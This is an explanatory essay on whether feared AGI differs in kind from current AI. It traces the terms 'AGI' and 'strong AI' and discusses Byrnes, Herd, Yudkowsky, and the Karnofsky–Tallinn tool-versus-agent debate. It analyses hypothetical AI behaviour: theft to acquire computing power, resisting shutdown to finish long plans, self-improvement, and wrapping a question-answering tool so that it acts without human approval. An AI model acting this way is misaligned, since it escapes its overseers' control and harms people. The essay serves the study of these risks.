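# Is the AI that safety researchers fear a different kind of thing from today's AI, and should it have a different name?

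## What do "narrow AI" and "AGI" mean, and where did the words come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people do with their minds, and the term also refers to the machines themselves. Spam filters, chess programs and chatbots all count as AI. Most warnings about catastrophe from AI are instead about a general and autonomous intelligence, which did not exist when people first gave the warnings. Some sceptics think the warnings are persuasive because they conflate the two. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that worried people had failed to distinguish recent advances in one aspect of AI from "the enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the danger, quoted him in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) and denied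 that risk researchers had made this mistake. It is hard to say who was right without first settling what the words mean.

Most AI today rests on machine learning. In older programs, a person wrote the rules, such as one that moves an email to the spam folder if it contains certain phrases. In machine learning, the person writes a procedure that works out the rules from examples. The program makes a guess about an example, a formula measures how wrong the guess was, and the procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the next guess is slightly less wrong. After enough repetitions, these numbers let the program do a task that nobody wrote rules for. A neural network, the type of learning program behind most recent progress, consists of layers of simple arithmetic units and can contain billions of these numbers.

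People cannot easily inspect a neural network to find out how it does a task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of an imaginary bank in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter they circulated in 2011. The bank uses a learning program to recommend mortgage applicants and keeps their race hidden from it, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. If the program is of a transparent type, an auditor might discover that it relies on addresses in poor districts, but if it is a complicated neural network, the auditor may never find out why the rate is falling.

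A narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. The AI researchers Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel used the phrase for programs that play chess, diagnose illnesses, drive cars or prove theorems, and their *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* placed "the vast bulk" of the field under it. A famous later example is AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. It had learned from records of human games and then from games against versions of itself, and it chose each move by combining what it had learned with a search through possible continuations. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, having learned from structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment.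 Neither program can do the other's task, but both are extremely good at their own, so calling a system narrow does not imply that it is weak.

Language models are harder to classify. A language model is a neural network that engineers first train to predict text, one fragment at a time, and then train further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use software. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Because the text covers nearly everything people write about, a single model can translate a letter, find a fault in a program and explain a tax rule, even though predicting the next fragment looks like a very narrow task. Researchers disagree about whether such a model still counts as narrow.

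### Strong AI, real AI, AGI

The founders of the field didn't need a special word for general intelligence, because it was their goal. *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the newsletter jasmi.news, traces the idea to 1947, when Alan Turing proposed machines that could do any job a human computer could do, and to the Dartmouth research project that John McCarthy set in motion in 1955 to study the simulation of human intelligence. Decades of disappointment followed, and the programs that did work, from the 1980s on, were mostly trained for a single purpose, such as playing backgammon. By the end of the century, "AI" in practice meant such programs, and people who still wanted general intelligence had to find another name for it.

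One candidate, "strong AI", already had a different meaning. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) distinguished "weak" AI, which treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind, from "strong" AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things. He defined strong AI in order to argue against it. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants, including questions whose answers the story left unstated. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following English instructions for matching one set of Chinese symbols with another. His answers might pass for a native speaker's, but he would still not understand any Chinese. He concluded that the computer did not understand the stories either.

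Searle's argument doesn't depend on how many things a program can do. Schank's program was extremely narrow, yet "partisans of strong AI", as Searle called them, credited it with understanding. A machine that could do every job on earth might still have no understanding in Searle's sense. His distinction is therefore independent of the one between narrow and general AI, and anyone who later used "strong AI" to mean "AI that can do everything" was giving an existing phrase a new meaning.

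The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). The paper is mainly about how self-replicating molecular factories would affect the balance of power between states, and it discusses AI as a second technology with similar effects. By "advanced artificial general intelligence", Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. He added that they need not resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

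Gubrud also argued briefly that a machine that matched human intelligence would probably surpass it. Such a machine could reason as people do, but it would not get tired or distracted, would have direct access to fast calculation and stores of facts, and could be copied without a twenty-year education. He mentioned the view that such machines would inevitably escape human control, but he was more afraid of rival states each owning a fully automated war machine.

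Gubrud's phrase did not spread. The one that did apparently arose independently, in an email discussion about a book title that Goertzel recounts in his blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011). In about 2002, he and Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel knew this title would cause trouble because it implied that everyone else's AI was fake. He asked friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. He dates the book to 2005, though others cite it as 2007. He learned about Gubrud only some years afterwards.

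Goertzel was less sure of the details when he told the story again in AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*. He said the term was proposed by either Legg or Peter Voss, another AI researcher on the email list, and guessed that both men may think they invented it. He also gave another reason for dropping "Real AI". He was applying machine learning to genetic data at the time, and that work was real AI too, "just a different kind".

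Other candidates included "broad AI" and "wide AI". "Strong AI" was the obvious rival, because the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil already used it in roughly the sense Goertzel wanted. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of a program like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He also objected that philosophers had been using "strong AI" in Searle's sense for two decades. "General intelligence" had a respectable history in psychology, where the "g factor" is the common element that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

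The new name was meant to distinguish a group of researchers as much as a type of machine. Pennachin and Goertzel presented the projects in their book as "quite different" from ordinary AI work because those projects explicitly aimed at general intelligence. That aim was slightly disreputable at the time. Temple University's web page on the field's history, *Artificial General Intelligence*, says that "human-level AI" was only then becoming "less taboo (though still far from popular)".

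By 2011, people mainly concerned with AI's dangers were also using the term. Bostrom and Yudkowsky called AGI "the emerging term of art used to denote 'real' AI", using the adjective Goertzel had dropped from his book's title. They described an emerging consensus that existing programs lacked generality. The chess program Deep Blue, for example, could not play checkers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn to do what the other does, while a human can learn both by watching. By this comparison, the programs of 2011 were limited to particular tasks, as bees and beavers are, though some performed theirs better than any human.

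### What risk researchers fear

The feared system is more capable than people, pursues goals that its makers did not intend, and cannot be corrected once the mistake shows. Even without hating anyone, it may treat people and their attempts to stop it as obstacles, or treat people as material, if it plans well and its goal leaves out something people care about. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described a common example at the time, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and it converts the whole solar system into computing equipment to do so, exterminating humanity along the way. The worst versions of the worry involve a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Yudkowsky thought AI might pass the human level quickly, because a machine could improve its own design,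 add more hardware and run on components much faster than nerve cells.

Yudkowsky used the solar-system story with some reserve. A sceptic might raise it against any one-paragraph definition of good behaviour, and he pointed out that it frightens an audience only because everyone can see at once that the behaviour is wrong. An AI that fully grasped whatever lets people see this might not need crude safeguards. He called his aim Friendly AI, meaning a powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. "Friendliness" is the corresponding property, and he did not mean by it that engineers should copy the human instinct for friendship. He ruled out safety measures that depend on keeping the machine stupid or misinformed, since those would fail as it improved, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. He therefore focused on getting its goals right.

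Most researchers now call this kind of work alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The term overlaps a good deal with "Friendly AI" but doesn't mean the same thing. A system that faithfully carried out a dictator's wishes would be aligned with its user but not Friendly. Alignment also applies to systems of any strength, so stopping a chatbot from inventing legal citations can count as alignment, while Yudkowsky reserved "Friendly AI" for systems that had advanced to "making real-world plans in pursuit of goals".

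### How general, and general in what sense?

Goertzel had doubts about all three words in "artificial general intelligence." He disliked "artificial" because it suggests a tool, and he expected AGIs to be agents, systems that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal. He thought nobody had a clear idea what "intelligence" means. He disliked "general" because every real system will be better at some problems than at others. In the podcast he noted that the mathematician Marcus Hutter had described a truly general intelligence in theory, but that it would need infinite computing power. Human beings are not fully general either, so definitions of AGI usually use human ability as the standard. The *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines AGI as skill across at least the range of intellectual tasks that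 a human being can manage.

Comparing AI with a human being leaves open which human being is meant. Legg now separates "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which can also do exceptional things such as devising a new scientific theory. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Two people who agree on all the facts about a machine can therefore disagree about whether it is AGI because they use different definitions.

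Having many skills is also different from being able to acquire new ones. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later volume on AGI, Wang and Goertzel included the ability to generalise to "fundamentally new areas" as part of AGI. A machine with ten thousand trained skills but no capacity to learn another would not meet that criterion. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight notions of generality used in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it accepts, and whether it copes with data unlike anything in its training. A system can score high on one of these and low on another, so it can be unclear which of two systems is more general.

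People also disagree about whether the definition should cover only ability or inner qualities as well. Legg and Hutter, in 2008, considered only ability when they equated intelligence with "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". So did the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. As the jasmi.news essay recounts, Goertzel's early definition required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control as well as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, whereas Gubrud had already dismissed such inner qualities. The term has therefore never had a single meaning, even among the people who can claim to have introduced it.

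Other definitions are based on AI's effects on the world. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, preferred the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, combines ability and economics in defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its contract with Microsoft reportedly once defined AGI as systems able to earn $100 billion in profit.

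The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. OpenAI's definition requires autonomy, but researchers at DeepMind have argued that AGI does not need it. Karnofsky's phrase seems to cover even a machine with no goals, if it changed society as much as industrialisation did. In 2001 Yudkowsky feared machines that make plans and act on them, but a system could meet several of the definitions above without doing either.

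## What would make the feared AI different in kind?

An AGI that made no plans and took no actions would lack much of what people fear. Yoshua Bengio (2024), one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, warned of a race towards "entities that are smarter than humans and pursue their own goals". Both traits already exist in limited form. AlphaGo outplayed people at Go, and it pursued a goal in the thin sense that it chose its moves in order to win. Anyone who thinks the feared AI is different in kind has to explain how it would differ from AlphaGo in more than degree.

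### Byrnes's two columns

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2024) tried to explain the difference to a general audience in *“Artificial General Intelligence”: an extremely brief FAQ*. Its central table contrasts future AI that is "like today's AI but better" with what Byrnes means by AGI, which would be "like the arrival of a new intelligent species on our planet".

Byrnes's main example of a right-column system is an AI that could take seed capital and found a company as skilfully as the most competent and experienced human chief executive working remotely. Its owner could repeat this with millions of copies, each costing ten cents an hour to run. Byrnes also expects such systems to invent new science from scratch, cooperate on the scale of a civilisation and steer robots skilfully after very little practice. He said that ChatGPT did not belong in this column and that the right-column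 thing "does not currently exist". In the original wording of March 2024, he conceded the same about GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. He took the column seriously anyway because human brains, which do not work by magic, already do these things.

*Response to Blake Richards* (2022), Byrnes's reply to a neuroscientist who doubted that AGI was a useful idea, contains an earlier version of the table and clearer examples of how a right-column system would behave. If asked to predict the shapes of proteins without knowing how, the system would download AlphaFold or, if nobody had invented it yet, read the textbooks and start trying to invent it. If asked for a better solar cell, it would notice that its simulations would run faster on more computers, consider renting some, notice that this costs money, and consider stealing the money. The same search for means produces both the idea of renting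 and the idea of stealing, so a designer can't easily remove the second and keep the first.

Seth Herd, who also writes about AI safety, made a related case in May 2024. He thought "AGI" could by then fairly describe language models and wanted a separate name for the system that raises the central danger. He called it "strong AGI", meaning an AI with all of humans' mental abilities and more, including the ability to act on its own and to keep learning. (Searle's "strong AI" is unrelated.) Herd's argument starts from an AI that can think about any topic. Some topics will lie outside its training, so it must teach itself about them, and its goals may shift as its beliefs change. It can also think about its own goals, which it may then revise, and its own workings, which it may find ways to improve. A chatbot that lacks these abilities could behave perfectly well even if no one had solved the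 problems they bring.

Herd compared a bomb with a tiger. A bomb goes off because a person makes a decision or a mistake, while a hungry tiger can find its prey and get past the defences. He thought that tools can do harm too, and he admitted that the line between the two is blurred, since a system that only answers questions might have implicit goals. He also expected people to build strong AGI soon after the limited sort, because the missing abilities are useful and, he thought, easy to add. That expectation slightly weakens the claim of a difference in kind, because if a few additions would turn a language model into strong AGI, the two are not very different inside.

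### Mechanism, property and consequence

"Different in kind" can mean that the feared AI works by a different mechanism, that it has a property existing AI lacks, or that its failures have different consequences, which people could not undo. People can easily argue for one of these and then claim another.

Byrnes thinks the feared AI would differ in mechanism, among other ways. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, he discusses brain-like AGI as "a qualitatively different next-generation AI". His interviewer sought him out because he was surprised that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become so capable while remaining friendly and open to correction. If the next generation works differently, we may be able to infer little about its behavior from Claude Code's.

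But a new mechanism need not bring a new danger. IBM's engineers wrote much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge by hand, while AlphaGo learned to judge Go positions from games, yet AlphaGo was no more dangerous, because both systems could only play a board game. An AI can also gain a new property, such as agency, without a new mechanism. A language model that writes one reply and stops is barely an agent. Engineers can make it one by feeding its replies back to it and letting it run the commands it proposes, without changing any of the numbers inside the network.

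The same system can have different consequences depending on where it is used. An engineer can restart a simulation after a flight-control program crashes the simulated aircraft, but the same failure in a real aircraft kills the passengers. Irreversible harm also doesn't require intelligence, since a fault in a simple early-warning program could help start a nuclear war.

Warnings about extinction are about what AI would do, and the people who give them have not always thought that it would need a new mechanism. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, discussed the group's plans with Karnofsky and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser was as worried as anyone in the room about what AGI would do, but he thought the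 easiest route to it was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", meaning a clumsy assembly of parts that mostly existed already.

### Which properties would matter?

If neither a new mechanism nor a high score is enough to make an AI different in kind, the case depends on particular properties. Five come up repeatedly: breadth, learning after training, pursuit of long-term goals, self-improvement, and superhuman ability.

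Breadth comes in degrees and can't be measured on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even a very capable AI may fail at tasks people find obvious. Neither such failures alone nor a high IQ test score would settle whether an AI has general intelligence. On this view, there may be no recognisable moment when a machine becomes general.

Byrnes's exchange with Richards nevertheless suggests a threshold, which is the ability to build systems for many different tasks. Richards had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning algorithm can outperform all others across every possible task. He accepted that the theorem covers many bizarre tasks that nobody cares about, and that intelligence as general as a human's is possible. He still doubted that one system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials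 and chat about a visit from your grandmother. Byrnes changed the list so that the system had to *build* something that could do each of these. The young John von Neumann, one of the most versatile mathematicians of the twentieth century, might manage any item on that list if he had a computer cluster, the relevant literature, money and thirty years. Folding proteins has little in common with directing traffic, but working out what sort of system would do each job, and then building it, may take much the same skill.

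A machine with that skill could fill the gaps in its own abilities, which seems more important than starting with a few more of them. But Byrnes said he was not claiming a sharp line between his columns. The danger depends on breadth because a narrow system knows too little about the world to act against people. AlphaGo could not resist an engineer who wanted to switch it off, because it has no representation of engineers or switches. Breadth alone isn't dangerous, though, and Byrnes allowed that language models might be both fairly general and safe.

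Learning after training looks more like a property that a system either has or lacks, because the numbers inside a network either change during use or stay fixed. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* describes the knowledge of language models as frozen once training ends. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a frozen model can use a document that someone pastes into the conversation, and engineers can give it a file of notes that it rereads and adds to. It is unclear how far good notes could replace real learning. The property matters for safety because a test only covers the system as it was that day. A frozen model has the same numbers a year later, but a model that has spent the year learning could have acquired abilities and habits that nobody examined. The speed of learning also matters, because developers can retest a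 model as it changes if it learns slowly.

The worry is mainly about long-range goals. The way a program works does not determine its goal. Byrnes gave the example of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself. With a different scoring formula, it would have learned suicide chess, in which each player tries to lose, and been just as good at it. Plans vary in length by degrees, from the next move to the next decade, but there is plausibly a threshold where a system's plans start to account for the people who might interrupt them. A system asked to run a company for ten years will do better if nobody shuts it down in the second year, whatever the company makes. It can work this out without a survival instinct if its plan is long enough and its picture of the world is broad enough. There is a separate, older dispute about whether builders can avoid the problem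 by making systems that only answer questions.

Yudkowsky treated self-improvement as a matter of degree. In the 2013 conversation he proposed a ten-point scale with a bacterium at zero and a superintelligent machine at ten, and put humans at about two. He first offered it as a scale of "reflectivity", and Steinhardt said he could accept the score if it measured self-modification. People can study and form habits, but they can't edit their own neurons. Yudkowsky worried that each self-modification could be a critical failure. Learning a new fact leaves a system's learning procedure unchanged, but when the system rewrites the part that chooses its actions or approves later rewrites, one error can distort its purpose from then on. The damaged system would then have to detect the error itself.

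People usually place the threshold for self-improvement at the point where each improvement helps produce the next. *Foom & Doom 1*, also by Byrnes, describes the classic "foom" scenario, in which a small team's unimpressive program becomes a superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. He concedes that such jumps are rare in technologies that promise enormous profits, because somebody has usually found the valuable step earlier. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and an improved baseball bat shape introduced in 2025. These show that people can overlook a good idea for decades, but neither is a case of a technology improving itself.

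Ability beyond the human level is the easiest property to imagine as a matter of degree. Byrnes writes that a machine could outdo von Neumann by copying itself, assembling a team of AIs with different skills, thinking faster, and perhaps thinking better, by holding more complex ideas in mind at once. He estimates that silicon chips are about 10,000,000 times faster than the brain, so a machine would still have a hundredfold speed advantage even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing work among parallel units. The estimate is crude, and faster thinking would not shorten the time a laboratory experiment takes to run.

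The people in charge of a machine can check its work and outplan it while they are more capable than it is. At some point as it passes the human level, they no longer can, even if nothing special happens inside the machine. AlphaGo passed that point in Go without hurting anyone, so superhuman ability is dangerous only in fields that affect people's control over the machine, such as persuasion, computer security or strategy. A system might pass that point in one of these fields years before it does in another.

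Some writers think that a truly general AI would have to have all of these properties. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* compares an AGI that can engineer nanotechnology but has had its ability to deceive removed to one that can drive red cars but not blue ones. If this is right, the dangerous properties would arrive together and the transition could be abrupt. Existing systems give this view little support, since language models have great breadth but their knowledge is fixed after training, and AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Defenders of the view can fairly reply that none of these systems is an AGI, but then no system built so far could count against it.

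### The case for a difference in degree

A reader of Byrnes's FAQ objected that future AI could fit both descriptions in his table, a better version of today's AI and something like a new species. The reader argued that as a language model gains a longer working memory, the ability to handle more than text, a robot body and better reasoning, it will gradually come to look like a new intelligent species. Agency also lies on a spectrum, the reader said, so the point at which people stop calling a model a tool is subjective. Byrnes replied that this reader was not his target audience. The table is meant to correct the picture of someone on the street who hears "like ChatGPT but better" and imagines fewer mistakes and better essays. That is a reasonable defence of the table as a way of teaching, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a continuous series of machines could connect today's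 AI to the feared AI even if people picture the two very differently.

The history of tool use favours the reader. In a different 2022 objection, a commenter on *Response to Blake Richards* suggested that a bigger GPT with more training in using tools might just pass the threshold of being general. At that time, he said, the model could often name the right biology software and the command to start it, but could not run it. Engineers have since connected models to programs and trained them to use the connection, so one item that seemed to separate the columns turned out to be something they could add to a language model.

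*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, written almost three years after the announcement of GPT-3, describes progress towards general AI as "fast, but smooth". It predicts that future advances will resemble past ones and will not completely break existing alignment techniques. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* takes the opposite view. It accepts that research on existing models may be right about those models, but argues that the more pessimistic theory was always about a different kind of system.

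Smooth growth in ability makes a sudden new mechanism less likely, but old evidence could still become unreliable. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky explained this by imagining draws from a barrel. If every draw is independent and comes from the same mixture, and a thousand draws have gone well, he would happily trust the next one. (A standard rule of probability, due to Laplace, would put the chance of failure at 1 in 1,002.) The calculation fails if the next draw comes from another barrel. This happens when ten thousand successful runs in simulation are followed by one run in the real world. Yudkowsky thought it also happens when a system becomes superintelligent, because many conditions then change that its designers never had a chance to vary. He called this problem context change, meaning that a shift in an AI's abilities or situation makes its earlier good behaviour a poor guide to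 its later behaviour.

Steinhardt doubted that failure would be so abrupt. He said that a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked before would not function well to begin with, and that human brains keep working even after losing a part. Yudkowsky answered that brains, too, are only what worked the last ten million times, and that they cope badly with novelties such as high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt thought people "don't go that haywire". Both seem right about humans. People in modern surroundings have mostly stayed sane, but they have also taken up diets that their inherited instincts did not prepare them for. It is unclear which outcome is the better model for an AI whose abilities have gone beyond what its tests covered.

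Yudkowsky's best-known support for the view that the feared AI differs in degree came in a passing remark to Amodei, who had asked whether a general-purpose vision module, of the kind Google might build with neural networks, would be safe to put inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about ordinary statistical learning, and even about programs that learn policies (rules for choosing actions), so long as the policies did not govern how the system modified itself. But he added that this applied at the present level of power, and that he would be "much more worried" if someone ran present-day algorithms on a moon-sized computer.

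If a difference in kind is one that more of the same ability cannot bridge, this remark supports a difference in degree, because a larger computer is enough to turn harmless algorithms into frightening ones. It also undermines the common argument that the feared AI would be harmless because it is merely today's AI with more computing power. The remark is weak evidence, however, because Yudkowsky did not say which algorithms he meant or what he thought they would do. A moon-sized computer would only make a spam filter faster, but the extra power would matter far more to a program that searches through possible plans or can keep learning from huge amounts of data. AI companies have used vastly more computing power since 2013, but they have also changed their methods, so the years since have not tested whether more power alone would make the same algorithms frightening.

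### A critical mass

In nuclear physics, more of the same material can have a completely different effect. Doubling a heap of gunpowder roughly doubles the energy it can release. But when an atom in a lump of uranium-235 splits, it throws out neutrons, some of which split other atoms while the rest escape through the surface. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes.

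Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If *k* is less than 1, every chain dies out, and one split leads to an average of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) splits in total, counting the first. That is 2 splits when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. If *k* is greater than 1, each generation is on average larger than the one before, until the material flies apart or someone intervenes. The mechanism is the same in both cases, and the quantity of uranium changes smoothly between them, but the consequences are very different.

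Self-improving AI might behave in the same way, with *k* as the number of further improvements, each of equal size, that one improvement lets the system make unaided. People who saw only the smooth growth in ability could then describe the trend correctly but still misjudge the danger. The total climbs steeply before *k* reaches 1, so anyone measuring that total would have some warning.

The analogy begins to fail when we try to measure *k*. Physicists can estimate it while a pile of uranium is still safe, by adding material a little at a time and counting neutrons, but there is no agreed way to estimate it for an AI. An AI's *k* may also change. Improvements may become harder to find, or may have to wait for new chips and slow experiments, so a process that began with *k* above 1 could drop below 1 and die out. An AI with long-range goals might also make plans about the people who can stop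 it, which a pile of uranium cannot do. Finally, *k* measures only self-improvement. An AI that never altered itself would have a *k* of zero, but it could still become dangerous by planning further ahead than its overseers.

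## Is an AI that only answers questions a different kind of thing from one that acts?

A machine that plans further ahead than its overseers might still be harmless if it only shows them its plans. Holden Karnofsky, who was running the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2011, thought that whether a machine acted on its plans mattered more than how clever it was. People had been asking him whether to donate to the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), and he noticed that its supporters assumed a powerful AI would act on its own. He argued about this for six weeks, by phone and then by email, with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype and put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*).

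Karnofsky (2012) made the argument again in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long public critique. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, read a draft and admitted that his colleagues had never answered the point clearly in writing.

### Google Maps as a model for AGI

Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example of what he called a tool, in the part of the critique that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result, in this case by driving the car.

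Some programs can either act or only answer questions. IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and spoke its answers aloud, but it could also have listed its top candidate answers on a screen, with a score beside each.

Karnofsky thought that even an AGI could work like Google Maps, and that this should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", since practically all existing software could run as a tool. He distinguished his tool from the "oracle" that safety writers already discussed. They usually imagined an oracle as an agent with its own goals, locked in a box, that answers questions because its makers have left it nothing else to do. His tool would have no goals of its own. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but nothing in its instructions would make it mislead the user on purpose.

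### The program, line by line

On 18 May 2011 Karnofsky sent Tallinn a sketch of the program he had in mind. With the names changed to plainer ones, it runs roughly like this:

```
goal = work_out_what_user_wants(request)
best_score = minus infinity
for each action in list_of_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
    if score > best_score:
        best_score = score
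        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

Suppose a mayor asks how to protect her town from floods. The program's first line turns her request into a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome by how close it is to what she wants. Karnofsky assumed the program would need to understand her only as well as another person would.

The loop then goes through a fixed list of actions, such as raising the river wall, moving the lowest houses or planting forest upstream. For each action, the program predicts what would happen, using a fixed body of data too large for any person to read. It scores the predicted outcome and keeps the action if the score is the highest so far. If *A* is the list of actions, *D* the data, *f* the prediction function and *U* the utility function, the loop finds the action *a* in *A* for which *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)) is largest.

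The last line shows the mayor the winning plan. Karnofsky imagined something like a route map, which would break the plan into parts and let her see its predicted results at different dates and under different assumptions.

Only the prediction function had to do something that neither people nor computers could do in 2011. Karnofsky expected engineers to build it by working out how people make predictions and running the same method on better hardware. He pointed out that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic almost overnight without rewriting their own code.

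Critics asked where the data would come from, since gathering data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could recommend gathering more data and let people decide. Once a step of human review had clearly proved unnecessary, people could drop it and let the tool collect such data itself.

If `report` is replaced with `execute`, the program that advised the mayor to raise the river wall orders the concrete instead. Its predictions, scores and winning plan stay the same. Karnofsky took this as good news, because a programmer who can separate the calculation from the execution can leave the execution out. But anyone who has the program can also put it back. One commenter on the reposted objection imagined a tool that works out a plan for peace on earth, displays it, and prompts the user to press Enter.

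### Tallinn's master program

Tallinn had made the same point before he saw the sketch. He imagined someone writing a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends that data. The master program needs no intelligence of its own because the tool supplies it.

Karnofsky granted that it was probably easy to turn an AI that only answers questions into one that acts, though he thought a program that could only send data might achieve less than a well-funded human. He mainly doubted that anyone sensible would do it. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect the car to it, and that connecting it is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

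Tallinn thought competition would tempt owners to let such systems act by themselves. If several groups had one, each would want better predictions than its rivals and less time spent waiting for a human to read its system's last answer. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure existed but didn't think it mattered much, because the first reckless owner would probably win without letting the tool act by itself, by asking it how to build superweapons and then building them.

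He therefore thought misuse by people was the main danger. A greedy owner would ignore research on Friendliness, while a well-meaning one who accepted checks from other people would be safe without it. If some programmers chose to launch agents in a race for power, he wanted security measures to stop them. He concedes a lot here for someone who defends tools as the safer design, since a machine that lets its owner conquer the world is not safe in any ordinary sense. But his argument does change what people should work on, from Friendliness to preventing misuse.

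Gwern later developed the argument from competition in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The slowest step limits how fast a process can run. If a machine takes ten minutes to produce a plan and a person takes ten minutes to check it, the job takes twenty minutes, and removing the person would make it twice as fast. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the job takes eleven minutes with the person and one without, so removing the person would make it eleven times as fast. The benefit of removing human approval therefore grows as the machine improves, and may come to outweigh some loss of quality.

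Gwern added that agents would be better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run or how long to spend on a problem can learn more from the same resources than one that has to use whatever it is given. An agent can always choose to only answer, so in principle it never has to do worse than a tool. In practice it has to learn when acting helps, and that can take a lot of resources.

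### Narrow, or an oracle in disguise?

Tallinn also doubted that Karnofsky's machine was a coherent idea. Karnofsky had said it might easily be able to cure every disease and design all-powerful weapons, yet be unable to improve its own prediction method. Tallinn answered that it might be a narrow AI, safe only because it was well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people. Otherwise, he said, it was really an oracle, a general question-answerer that seemed safe because the two men were imagining only narrow uses for it.

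Karnofsky accepted neither description. He argued that evolution had shaped human prediction through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and that even a much smarter machine might struggle to do better without running its own trials. He also argued that great intelligence doesn't guarantee precise predictions of other creatures, since people can't predict exactly what an insect will do next. And if the machine could improve itself, its owner could choose not to ask it to.

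These replies make Karnofsky's machine more plausible but not much safer. A machine that cannot improve itself could still design the weapons, and one owner's decision not to ask for a better AI wouldn't stop other owners from asking for one.

For the sake of argument, Tallinn then agreed to treat the machine as a full AGI that outdid the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming. He asked why its prediction function would have no side effects, and what would stop the machine from taking over more computers to answer an extremely hard mathematical question. He called the prediction function "a rug" that hid all the potential problems. Karnofsky replied that people consider actions all the time without performing them. He said his program could suggest obtaining a computer but could not obtain one, because no line of its code could do that.

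That is true of the program as he wrote it. Tallinn doubted that anyone could fill in the word `predict` with something so powerful and still know what it contained. At the end he put the chance that the first AGI would be a tool, have no side effects and never help anyone make another sort of AGI at below 10 percent, and probably below 1 percent. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position. He thought their differences had more to do with how to handle uncertainty and how people would behave than with computer science.

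### Yudkowsky on search and prediction

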